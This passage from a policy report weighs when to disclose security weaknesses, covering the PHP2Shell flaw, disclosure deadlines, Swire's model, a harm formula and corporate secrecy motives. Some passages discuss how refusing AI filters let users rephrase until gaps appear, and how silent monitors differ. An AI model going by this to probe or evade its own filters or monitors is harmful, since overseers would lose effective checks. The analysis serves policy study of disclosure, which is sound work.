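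The studies differ partly because they sampled different flaws. The group RAND studied made its living from exploits and presumably kept those that others were unlikely to find, while many researchers search Android and browsers for flaws in the hope of rewards. Each method is also biased. RAND couldn't count outsiders who found a flaw and kept it secret, so its figure is probably too low. Herr and colleagues mostly counted people who reported the flaws they found, and it does no harm when such people find a flaw that someone else already knows about. For a popular product, the higher figures seem to be a better guide to how easily a flaw can be found, though neither study measured how often criminals find one. Both studies also describe a time when people did most of the searching.

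### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found, a PHP developer noticed that a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave half-built data behind. Nobody knew how to exploit this. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, explains that the security team worked by consensus and could not choose a fix because each option would break something else. The foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure". Everyone who knew about the problem was trying to protect users, and no outsider had set a deadline.

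On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a firm auditing PHP with AI tools under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to use the flaw to run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. PHP's developers then worked on the repair through weekends. Daubois (2026), a member of the security team, writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that they opened a proposed fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October. The fix changed 390 files. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the project ships only source code, so distributors such as Debian and Red Hat had to build the versions that people install. Close to 100 vendors were preparing under embargo for a release on Thursday 22 October.

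On the Tuesday, an anonymous post described the flaws, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and the security firm watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release a day earlier. In its advance notice, reproduced in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), PHP reserved the right to release even sooner if details became public or attacks began.

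The leak helped administrators less than supporters of full disclosure might hope. Daubois points out that it was right about the severity, but that the most repeated stopgap was for the second, related flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the stopgap that PHP's own advisory listed first. An administrator who trusted the rumours could have changed a setting and remained exposed to the worse flaw.

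One vendor, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, published repaired versions more than six hours before the new agreed time. Barnes (2026) gives both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that much of the information was already public and that other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replies that they had seen only failed attempts. The foundation adds that any attacker could study Chainguard's packages while everyone else waited. Barnes sides with the foundation, and it seems right that one vendor should not overrule a hundred others.

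According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP, and that night Chainguard found the flaw by giving an AI model a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP.

This is a problem for early announcements like those in Project Zero's trial. Google assumed that a product's name is of little use to attackers, which was reasonable when a search took an expert weeks. Here a hint about as specific as a product's name led to a successful search within hours. PHP is an obvious target, and someone might have run the same prompt without a hint. If so, keeping the flaw secret gave even less protection than the embargo relied on.

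### What attackers did with the flaws

Attackers may have had a short head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) cites an Amazon report of some exploitation before the embargo ended. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. The PHP Foundation says it knew of no working exploit at the time of release. Both accounts could be true, since the foundation's security team could not see every attack.

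The mass break-ins many people expected did not happen in the first week. On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 exploitation requests to one laboratory's sensors, but no publicly known break-in at a real organisation. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on honeypots he had made easy to exploit. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts against its sensors and two successes, both from the same address.

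Evidence of real victims came a day later. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security firm Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, two of them apparently in an environment affiliated with the US government. Most of the attacks were on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, had written their own exploit for that type of firewall and combined it with a flaw in Linux.

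In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of victims can't settle that, because the precautions may have kept it low. Large hosting companies had the patch in advance, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Whittaker credits both the embargo and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. The 71-day delay between Calif's report and the release seems to have been worthwhile, though the two years before the report are harder to defend. For most of those 71 days, no attack came to light, and defenders used the time to build a fix.

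### Shorter deadlines

AI weakens the case for long delays because it makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw before the vendor fixes it, and because it helps attackers work out a flaw from the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives both reasons for replacing Project Zero's 90 + 30 rule, and considers it reasonable to assume that attackers need almost no time to turn a patch into an exploit. If so, withholding details for 30 days after a patch mainly keeps them from defenders. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the team will allow 60 days before disclosure starting in February 2027, and 30 days starting in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

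The PHP case shows what these limits would have meant for a difficult repair, counting from 11 August and ignoring any extensions.

| Deadline | Date | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 September | Developers had not yet opened a proposed fix |
| 45 days | 25 September | Developers opened the proposed fix that day |
| 60 days | 10 October | Unfinished |
| 90 days | 9 November | Released 19 days earlier |

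Only the old 90-day limit would have left enough time. A shorter one might have forced PHP to choose a repair sooner, but from August its developers were motivated and short-staffed. A deadline works best on a vendor that could work faster but doesn't want to. Haste can also lead to faulty fixes. Even after ten weeks of work, one of the PHP2Shell fixes was incomplete, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had to correct it in November.

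The volume of reports adds to the strain. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software that used to yield a few a year. PHP's security team had worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July, and a person still works on every patch. Writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. That is a good argument against publishing a flaw before a fix exists, but it gives vendors no reason to expect attackers to wait for the fix.

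No single number of days therefore suits every flaw. Thirty days is sensible for a flaw that a vendor can repair in a week and deliver automatically. A vendor may need longer to patch a flaw like PHP2Shell, but could give users a tested stopgap much earlier, although this would also give attackers a hint. Many users will depend on such stopgaps anyway. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

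## Weighing what attackers gain against what defenders lose

Rescorla compared publishing with staying silent on the assumption that a patch would follow publication, which is usually true for software. But there may be no patch for a method of making a dangerous virus, or for a weakness common to every AI model of a certain type. A more general test has to estimate separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

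### Swire's four cases

Peter Swire proposed such a test in 2004. He started from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's model rates a disclosure on how much it would alert attackers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and on how much it would improve the defence, by showing how to repair the weakness or by making more people aware of it.

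| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: publication hardly matters (a street map already on sale) | Open source: publish (the code of a widely used encryption program) |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep secret (the route of a troopship) | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders (a warning about a suspect) |

Information sharing is the hardest case because both publishing information and withholding it do harm. Swire's abstract, which Farber (2004) circulated on a mailing list, gives the example of a suspect's name. Publishing the name would warn the suspect, but the FBI can't act on it if the CIA keeps it to itself.

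Armies can keep this kind of secret because they know who their own people are and can order them to change the defences. A software company often can't do either. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire imagines Microsoft trying to tell only its authorised representatives how to repair a flaw in Outlook, its email program. Thousands or even millions of people would need to know, and some would talk, given that even the much smaller PHP embargo leaked.

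According to Swire, the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, leads to better designs, and spreads good defences to other users. He thinks at least one of these assumptions often fails. With MIFARE, for example, better defences spread only slowly.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves to explain why secrecy is more useful on a battlefield than on the internet. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but not anyone who saw that person fall. The value of a hidden defence depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another. Soldiers storming a fort may die, so they get few attempts. Someone probing a *firewall*, a program that filters traffic into a network, can send thousands of messages from another country with almost no effort or risk.

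Swire gives the example of a program with twelve routes to a forbidden function. Its designer has set traps on eleven of them that permanently freeze the program. An attacker who has one copy and picks a route at random has an 11 in 12 chance of freezing it. An attacker with many copies can try the routes in turn, and will find the open one after 6.5 attempts on average and 12 at most.

Swire also suggests that a defender could move the pits between attacks, which would make old maps useless. If the program's designer could do the same after every attempt, the average number of attempts needed to get in would rise from 6.5 to 12. But someone who could make 12 attempts would still get in about 65% of the time, so moving the pits only helps much if each attempt takes a lot of resources.

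Some hidden defences reveal nothing when they work. A burglar can walk past a concealed camera many times without learning where it is. A monitor that silently records suspicious requests to an AI system is similar, at least until the company closes someone's account and so reveals that it was watching. A filter that refuses requests reveals more, because the user sees the refusal and can rephrase.

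It is hard to know how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thinks Swire underrated this difficulty, and that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn make bad decisions because they expect attackers to need weeks. Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate. This difficulty is also a reason to rely on keys. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, points out that defenders can calculate the work needed to guess a random key, but not the time an enemy will need to guess a secret design. On this view, the navy hides a troopship's route only because it has no better option.

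### Aitel's objection

When Swire asked the Full Disclosure mailing list for comments on the paper, Dave Aitel (2004) of the security firm Immunity called it "academic fluff". He thought arguments from physical objects fail for information. For example, people notice if someone steals their chair but may not notice if someone breaks into their computer. He also said the freezing program example contained an obvious mistake, but didn't say what it was.

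Swire (2004) replied the same day that he had only meant to show how much repeated attempts help an attacker, and asked what his mistake was. Aitel answered that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire took this as support for his emphasis on the number of attempts. He added that an attacker may not have continuous access to software on someone else's machine.

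Aitel objected that Swire used "attack" both for studying a program and for breaking into a computer that runs it. A researcher who controls the program can always restore it to an earlier state, so triggering a trap does them no harm. This makes secrecy weaker than Swire's example suggests. An attacker can practise on their own copy, so the first attack on a particular victim may come from someone who already knows where every trap is.

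Aitel was right about the example, and right that Swire had not defined "effective" secrecy or shown how to test his model. But the principle still holds that secrecy weakens when attackers can easily make repeated attempts. Aitel allowed one main exception, web applications, because researchers study them on machines they don't control. In 2004 he could call this one of very few such cases. The most capable AI models now run mainly on their developers' servers, so the exception covers much of what AI companies want to hide. A company can count a customer's requests, slow them down and close the account, though an attacker may open others. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the complete control that Aitel described.

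Another reader on the list, Barry Fitzgerald, thought Swire had exaggerated the difference between programmers and soldiers. Free-software advocates ask people to disclose the code of programs they distribute, but not of programs they modify and keep to themselves. By that standard, the open-source tradition gives no direct reason to publish a model that never leaves its developer's servers, so any reason to publish it has to come from the model's effects on other people.

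### What makes a disclosure useful to attackers

Swire's table doesn't show how to judge whether a disclosure helps either side a little or a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe break that question into smaller ones. For attackers, they begin with *counterfactual possession*, the possibility that attackers would have the knowledge even if nobody published it. Attackers may work it out themselves or get it from one another. The more likely this is, the less publication helps them.

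Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out because every group could use it as an excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible if the field can agree on a rule, but a company deciding alone would gain little safety by withholding a detail that its rival will certainly publish next month.

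Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useful only to people with money, equipment and further knowledge. A description of a defence may also help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can design something to evade it.

AI models can now supply some of the missing skill. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which would take a person about 20 hours. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did about as well. Such models make published knowledge easier to apply, but they also make unpublished knowledge easier to discover, so overall they could make secrecy either more or less valuable.

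### What makes it useful to defenders

Defenders may also already know what a disclosure would tell them. Another warning adds nothing if everyone knows about the danger, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect that a large platform with many AI researchers would often discover such dangers on its own. Disclosure helps defenders only if they can understand and use what they learn.

The next factor is how many more people would look for a solution. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) study when a government should release information that terrorists might use, and argue that many independent analysts usually do better than a few experts. In 2003 a doctoral student, Sean Gorman, used public information to map the US fibre-optic network and found its choke points. Terrorists would presumably have wanted the map, but it also showed cheap ways to make the network more resilient. Publicity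 can also push defenders to fix a weakness they already know about. Shapiro and Siegel credit official reports on poor defences at US nuclear power plants with helping to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

Having more people look for a solution helps little if none exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or a small change would remove it, whether defenders can detect an attack and whether detection is enough, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. In their example, if scientists had published uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have gained more power to destroy each other's cities, and centrifuge blueprints don't help anyone build better bunkers. Information about nuclear technology can therefore belong in either of Swire's opposite corners, depending on whether it concerns the guards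 at a power station or how to make a bomb.

The final factor is how hard it is to spread the solution. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. Blaze's method for copying master keys was harder to counter because each building's owner had to replace locks by hand. Most of these factors favor disclosure unusually strongly for software, because vendors can often patch it quickly and cheaply, and attackers have a good chance of finding its flaws anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws so often helps because of this combination, not because openness is good in general.

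### The Goldilocks zone

Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the *Goldilocks zone*. If everyone able to discover a technique could also use it, the share of each group that gains from publication is the share that could use it minus the share that would have found it anyway. The percentages here are invented.

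| Attackers | Could use it | Would find it anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Trained criminals | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| State laboratories | 95% | 90% | 5% |

Which attackers gain depends on what someone publishes. Even state laboratories would gain from a result that only a handful of scientists could reach. If someone publishes a finished exploit that anyone can run, novices gain too. A single AI project may produce several kinds of knowledge. A new scientific idea is most useful to skilled groups that had almost reached it, while working code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. Weights mainly help those who can't afford to train a model.

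Considering only the most capable attackers is therefore a mistake. Even if a company is right that a hostile state already knows a technique, publication could still give it to thousands of criminals who don't. A company may also make the opposite mistake, describing how a document would help novices when very few of them could follow it.

### Do the lessons of software apply to AI?

Hall and colleagues conclude that much of the security field's long experience with openness applies to AI developers. Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, and other researchers had used arguments from software security to defend publishing similar models.

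Their main objection is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that people are unlikely to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. The makers of Grover, a model that writes false news articles, found that once a detector had filtered its output, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

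Hall and colleagues' case for openness is strongest when the secret concerns a flaw in a maintained system, attackers can find the flaw on their own, and the maintainer can fix it and is more likely to do so if outsiders know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies when the published knowledge is itself a harmful ability, many attackers could not soon develop it themselves, and nobody can easily change whatever it would be used against.

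Both sets of premises can hold at once, for different secrets. A company that learns of a gap in its filter can fix the filter on its own servers and protect all its users the same day. If it publishes a better method for imitating voices, it has nothing on its servers to repair, and banks, employers and families have to defend against the method. Hall and colleagues themselves discuss ways AI differs from other security-critical systems. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude only tentatively that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

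The two positions are harder to reconcile over weaknesses in the models themselves. A company can block one wording of a dangerous request, but other wordings may still work, and the company may not know how to remove the model's underlying tendency to comply. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, such a weakness may be fundamental to the system, so publication could give attackers a method without giving anyone a repair. But customers can discover many of these wordings by trial and error, which supports Hall and colleagues. Since 2020, running models on company servers has made repairs easier to distribute, though not easier to invent. Repairs to open-weight models are hard even to distribute, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

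### An illustration with three cases

A simple formula shows how the factors combine. It is only an illustration.

*Change in harm from publishing = (1 − p)g − qaB*

Here *p* is the chance that attackers get the knowledge anyway, and *g* is the harm added if they have it, allowing for how well they can use it. The chance that publication brings a fix is *q*, which depends on how many people look for one and whether one exists. The share of affected systems that adopt the fix is *a*, and *B* is the harm the fix would prevent if they all adopted it. A positive result means publication does more harm than good. All the numbers in these cases are invented.

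| Case | *p* | *g* | *q* | *a* | *B* | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.7 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 48 | −18 |
| Hazard with no good remedy | 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 90 | 2.5 | +87.5 |
| Filter that anyone can probe | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The filter has a lower *B* because people who keep probing will find other gaps after the company closes one. Its *a* is 1 because the company runs the only copy.

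These answers are not equally secure. The next table gives the value at which each answer changes if the other estimates stay the same.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw: publication becomes harmful | Below 0.52 | Below 0.375 | Below 0.5 |
| Hazard: publication becomes helpful | Above 0.975 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Filter: publication becomes harmful | Below 0.8 | Below 0.25 | Below 0.5 |

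For the software flaw, the answer depends on estimates that people could reasonably dispute. If only half of all systems ever receive the patch, as Cisco Talos estimated for PHP, the benefit of publishing disappears. Basing *p* on the measured rediscovery rates, which were 20% at most, would also reverse the answer, to +32. But those rates leave out leaks and were measured before AI was used to search for flaws.

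For the hazard, no plausible change in a single defensive estimate would justify publishing. Even if a fix were certain and half the systems adopted it, it would prevent only 50 units of harm, while attackers would add 90. Someone who wants to publish would have to show either that attackers are almost sure to get the knowledge anyway or that it would add very little harm. Showing that parts of it are already online isn't enough, because the missing part may be what an attacker needs most.

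The filter is the closest case because lowering *p* from 0.9 to just under 0.8 would reverse the answer. The answers to Swire's questions about repeated attempts affect *p*. If a company allows unlimited free requests and tells users immediately when it has blocked one, attackers will probably learn the filter's gaps, and 0.9 is reasonable. If it checks customers' identities and closes accounts that probe the filter, *p* may be much lower. A company that wants to keep the design secret should therefore be able to say how much probing it has seen and how quickly it responds.

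Using one value of *p* for all attackers can also hide differences between them. Suppose a hostile state accounts for 60 of the 100 units of possible harm and has a 95% chance of getting the knowledge anyway, while criminals account for the other 40 and have a 10% chance. Publication then adds 3 units of expected harm from the state and 36 from the criminals, for a total of 39, whereas applying the state's 95% to everyone would give only 5.

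The formula is most useful for seeing what a claim leaves out. A company that says only that a detail "could help attackers" has claimed that *g* is above zero, but it has not addressed whether attackers would get the detail anyway or what defenders would do with it. The formula also does not depend on whether the company profits from secrecy. Swire later treated that as largely a separate question, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

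The formula leaves out timing, even though a fix is worth less if it comes a month after the attacks begin than if it comes before them. It also counts only security. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publication has other benefits, including scientific progress and public oversight, which may justify some increase in misuse. When the formula's result is near zero, these benefits could easily determine whether to publish.

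### Telling only some people

Besides publishing or staying silent, someone can tell only the people who can make a repair. Attackers then benefit only if the information leaks. If *r* is the chance of a leak, the formula becomes *r(1 − p)g − qaB*. Suppose *r* is 5% and the people told are as likely to produce a fix as the public would be.

| Case | Publish | Tell defenders privately |
|---|---|---|
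| Software flaw | −18 | −46.5 |
| Hazard with no good remedy | +87.5 | +2 |
| Filter that anyone can probe | −10 | −19.5 |

Private disclosure does better in every case, but only on the assumption that privacy leaves *q* unchanged. Without a deadline, *q* may fall, as critics of CERT/CC's early policy complained. For the software flaw, publication would be better if the chance of a fix after a private report fell from 60% to below about 24%. Coordinated disclosure uses a deadline to try to keep *q* high while *r* stays low.

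Reporting a weakness to a government can have a similar drawback. Shapiro and Siegel describe an analysis for the US Congress which found that companies are more willing to reveal weaknesses in their infrastructure to the government if they are protected from liability. That protection also makes them less likely to repair the weaknesses. An AI company's confidential report to an auditor or regulator may have the same problem if the recipient can't require changes.

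For the hazard, even private disclosure slightly increases harm unless the chance of a leak is below about 2.8%. Telling more experts makes both a remedy and a leak more likely, so it is better to choose a few people who could work on a defence than to inform a whole profession.

AI companies can also share a capability with defenders before releasing it generally. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and vetted security researchers access to Mythos to look for flaws in widely used software. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported 1,500 confirmed flaws, a number Anthropic expected to rise to as many as 3,900. Details were to follow as disclosure deadlines expired. Early access gives defenders a head start without publishing the model or the flaws. Organisations outside the project benefit when its members repair software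 that everyone uses, but they have to find the flaws in their own private code without the model.

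## Questions that separate safety reasons from commercial ones

A company may keep a secret because it protects people, because it makes money, or for both reasons. Swire discussed these incentives in a second article, published in 2006. In *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, Swire (2005) told the Full Disclosure list that they depend on two largely independent assessments: how disclosure affects security, and how it affects the organisation's competitive position. Swire calls these the *security motive* and the *competitive motive*, according to Cybersecurity Wiki.

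Swire found security and commercial motives among both open-source programmers and makers of proprietary software. Open-source programmers hide some firewalls for security, and use gaps in their licences to keep valuable code from competitors. Makers of proprietary software publish a great deal when they want a product to become a standard, or when large customers insist. An organisation's general attitude to openness is therefore a poor guide to why it withholds a particular detail.

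If we replace the security motive with the actual effect on security, there are four combinations.

| | Secrecy reduces expected harm | Secrecy does not reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gains | A company sells access to a dangerous model and keeps the weights | Manufacturers sell radios without telling buyers that the cipher is weak, as with TEA1 |
| The owner loses | A company gives up sales of a model that criminals would misuse | An agency leaves harmless choices unexplained and loses public trust, as with the NIST seeds |

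Evidence of a profit motive can't show whether a secret protects safety, because a profit-driven company may still be keeping something dangerous from criminals. Sincere concern for safety can't show it either, since criminals may already know what the company is hiding.

Motive still matters to outsiders because they often have to rely on the company's own judgement of the danger. Secrecy that costs the company money is better evidence that this judgement is sincere. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company believes a detail is dangerous. If secrecy is profitable, the company might withhold the detail 90% of the time when it believes in the danger and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Learning that the company withheld it raises the reader's estimate only to 53%. If secrecy loses the company money, it might withhold the detail 60% of the time when it believes in the danger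 and 10% when it doesn't, and the estimate rises to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

Withholding a model from sale is evidence of a safety motive only if the company gives up revenue by doing so. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell may gain publicity from the claim, or may lack the computers to serve more customers anyway.

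### When companies give both reasons at once

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The next day, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition but would become more important as models grew more powerful, according to Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*.

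Some critics suspected that OpenAI also withheld details of its training data because they would expose it to copyright claims. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. So one sentence in the report may have covered three motives, only one of which was safety.

Calling a detail "proprietary" does not show that keeping it secret protects the public. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions for a trade secret in US law: the information is not generally known, it has economic value for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to protect it. None of these conditions concerns danger to the public. The paper adds that most organisations simply assert trade secrecy, even for information that may not qualify. The *International AI Safety Report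 2026* (2026) accepts intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for saying little about training data, but warns that this makes it harder for auditors and researchers to assess how the data affects safety.

Comparing companies can help separate safety reasons from commercial ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though 55 of the 100 criteria were new and only 9 were unchanged, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score doesn't prove that the others could safely have published as much, because a company with less capable models has fewer dangerous details to hide.

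The scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are more telling because these companies averaged only 30, even though they let anyone download the weights of their flagship models. Attackers can already get the models themselves, so the companies would find it hard to argue that a description of the training data is too dangerous to publish. They probably withhold it for commercial or legal reasons.

### Rules for government secrets

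Governments have had to deal with mixed motives in their own officials. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 (text in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*), allows US officials to classify information only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and they can identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

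The official must also record who made the decision, give a brief reason, and mark which parts of the document are secret. The official must then set a date or event when the secrecy will end. If the official can't choose an earlier one, the secrecy lasts 10 years by default, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. The order exempts the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from these time limits.

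The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. These bans are hard to enforce because they depend on the official's purpose, and an official who wants to avoid embarrassment can usually describe some damage that disclosure might cause. The order therefore encourages people with authorised access to challenge decisions they think are wrong, and promises them an impartial review without retribution. Members of the public can also ask for a review of whether a particular document still needs to be secret, and can appeal against a refusal, but they must do so without seeing the document.

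A company can use a security label to serve its business interests. On 28 August 2008, an explosion at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. A tank about 80 feet away could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. When a federal safety board investigated, Bayer marked thousands of pages as "sensitive security information" under a port security law. *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, shows the chairman quoting an admission by Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, that one aim was to avoid public pressure to reduce the stock of the chemical.

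Buckner also cited "legitimate security concerns", according to The Washington Times (2009). Those concerns had some basis, since terrorists might well want to know how to reach such a tank. But the company's lawyers had told staff to apply the label liberally, to anything that mentioned equipment or piping for the chemical. On the night itself, Bayer also would not tell the emergency services for nearly three hours which chemicals were involved, and they had to tell some 40,000 residents to take shelter without knowing whether the smoke was toxic.

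In October 2009 Congress barred using this label to hide error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The ban, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, applies to private companies as well as agencies. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010) describes the ban's wording as nearly identical to the executive order's. No similar general rule covers an AI company that writes "redacted for safety" in its own report.

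### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

Rules about purpose are of little use if nobody independent reads the document. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and its senior lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. The trial judge offered to read the report privately, but the government refused again, so the judge treated its negligence as established and the widows won.

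The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1953 by six votes to three. In *U.S. v. Reynolds*, Chief Justice Vinson (1953) wrote that a judge should not insist on seeing a document if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. The court found such a danger because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. It also thought the widows could prove their case by questioning the surviving crew, since nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the accident. The widows settled for $170,000, 75% of the original award, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

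The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report attributed the crash to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. It mentioned secret electronic gear but gave no details. The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had lied.

The families lost. Aldisert (2005) held in *Herring v. United States of America* that they could not prove perjury, because the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the B-29 itself. The judge also pointed to details in the report that might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the altitude the mission required. The government had similarly argued that details that look trivial now may have been sensitive fifty years earlier, according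 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

That is a fair warning against judging old secrets in hindsight. But a clerk could have blacked out the squadron's name and the altitude and given the widows the findings about negligence. Nobody outside the government could have suggested this, because no judge had read the report. We don't know whether the Air Force wanted to hide its mistakes, but it probably withheld more than security required.

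### A procedure for judging a claim

The procedure in the next table is original to this report, and no court or agency uses it in this form. It combines the classification rules, the Bayer and Reynolds cases, and the comparison of attackers' gains with defenders' losses.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer | How to satisfy it in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company name a specific route to harm? | It says who could use the detail, what they could do with it, and what they could not do without it | "This could help bad actors" | Describe a frightening attack for which the detail is hardly needed |
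| Do attackers lack the knowledge, and would they still lack it after cheap probing or copying? | Skilled testers with ordinary customers' access tried to work it out and failed | "We have never published it" | Give the testers too little time, or choose weak ones |
| Do defenders get it privately? | People who can repair the system or protect others receive enough detail in time to act | Defenders learn about it from the news | Hold a vague briefing, or forbid the recipients to act on it |
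| Does the company remove only the dangerous part, and mark the gap? | It marks each cut, gives a reason, and describes what kind of material is missing | It withholds the whole document or cuts passages silently | Mark a few small cuts and leave awkward subjects out of the draft |
| Has someone without a commercial stake seen it? | An independent reviewer read everything and may disagree in public | The company's own lawyers approved the cuts | Show a paid reviewer selected passages and control what the reviewer publishes |
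| Is there a date or event that ends the secrecy? | "When the repair is out, and no later than 1 June" | "When it is safe" | Set a date and keep renewing it without a new review |
| Does the company apply the same rule when disclosure would flatter it? | It wrote the rule before seeing the results, and has withheld good news under it | It publishes details of successes and calls similar details of failures too sensitive | Withhold some minor good news as an example |

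If a company can't name a route to harm, its safety argument for secrecy fails, because there is no danger to weigh against the drawbacks of secrecy. Sometimes naming the route in public would give it away. The Supreme Court worried about this in Reynolds, and the executive order lets officials leave out a reason that would itself reveal a secret. A company in that position can explain the route to an independent reviewer. If it hasn't explained the route to anyone outside the company, readers should treat its claim as unsupported, though the claim may still be true.

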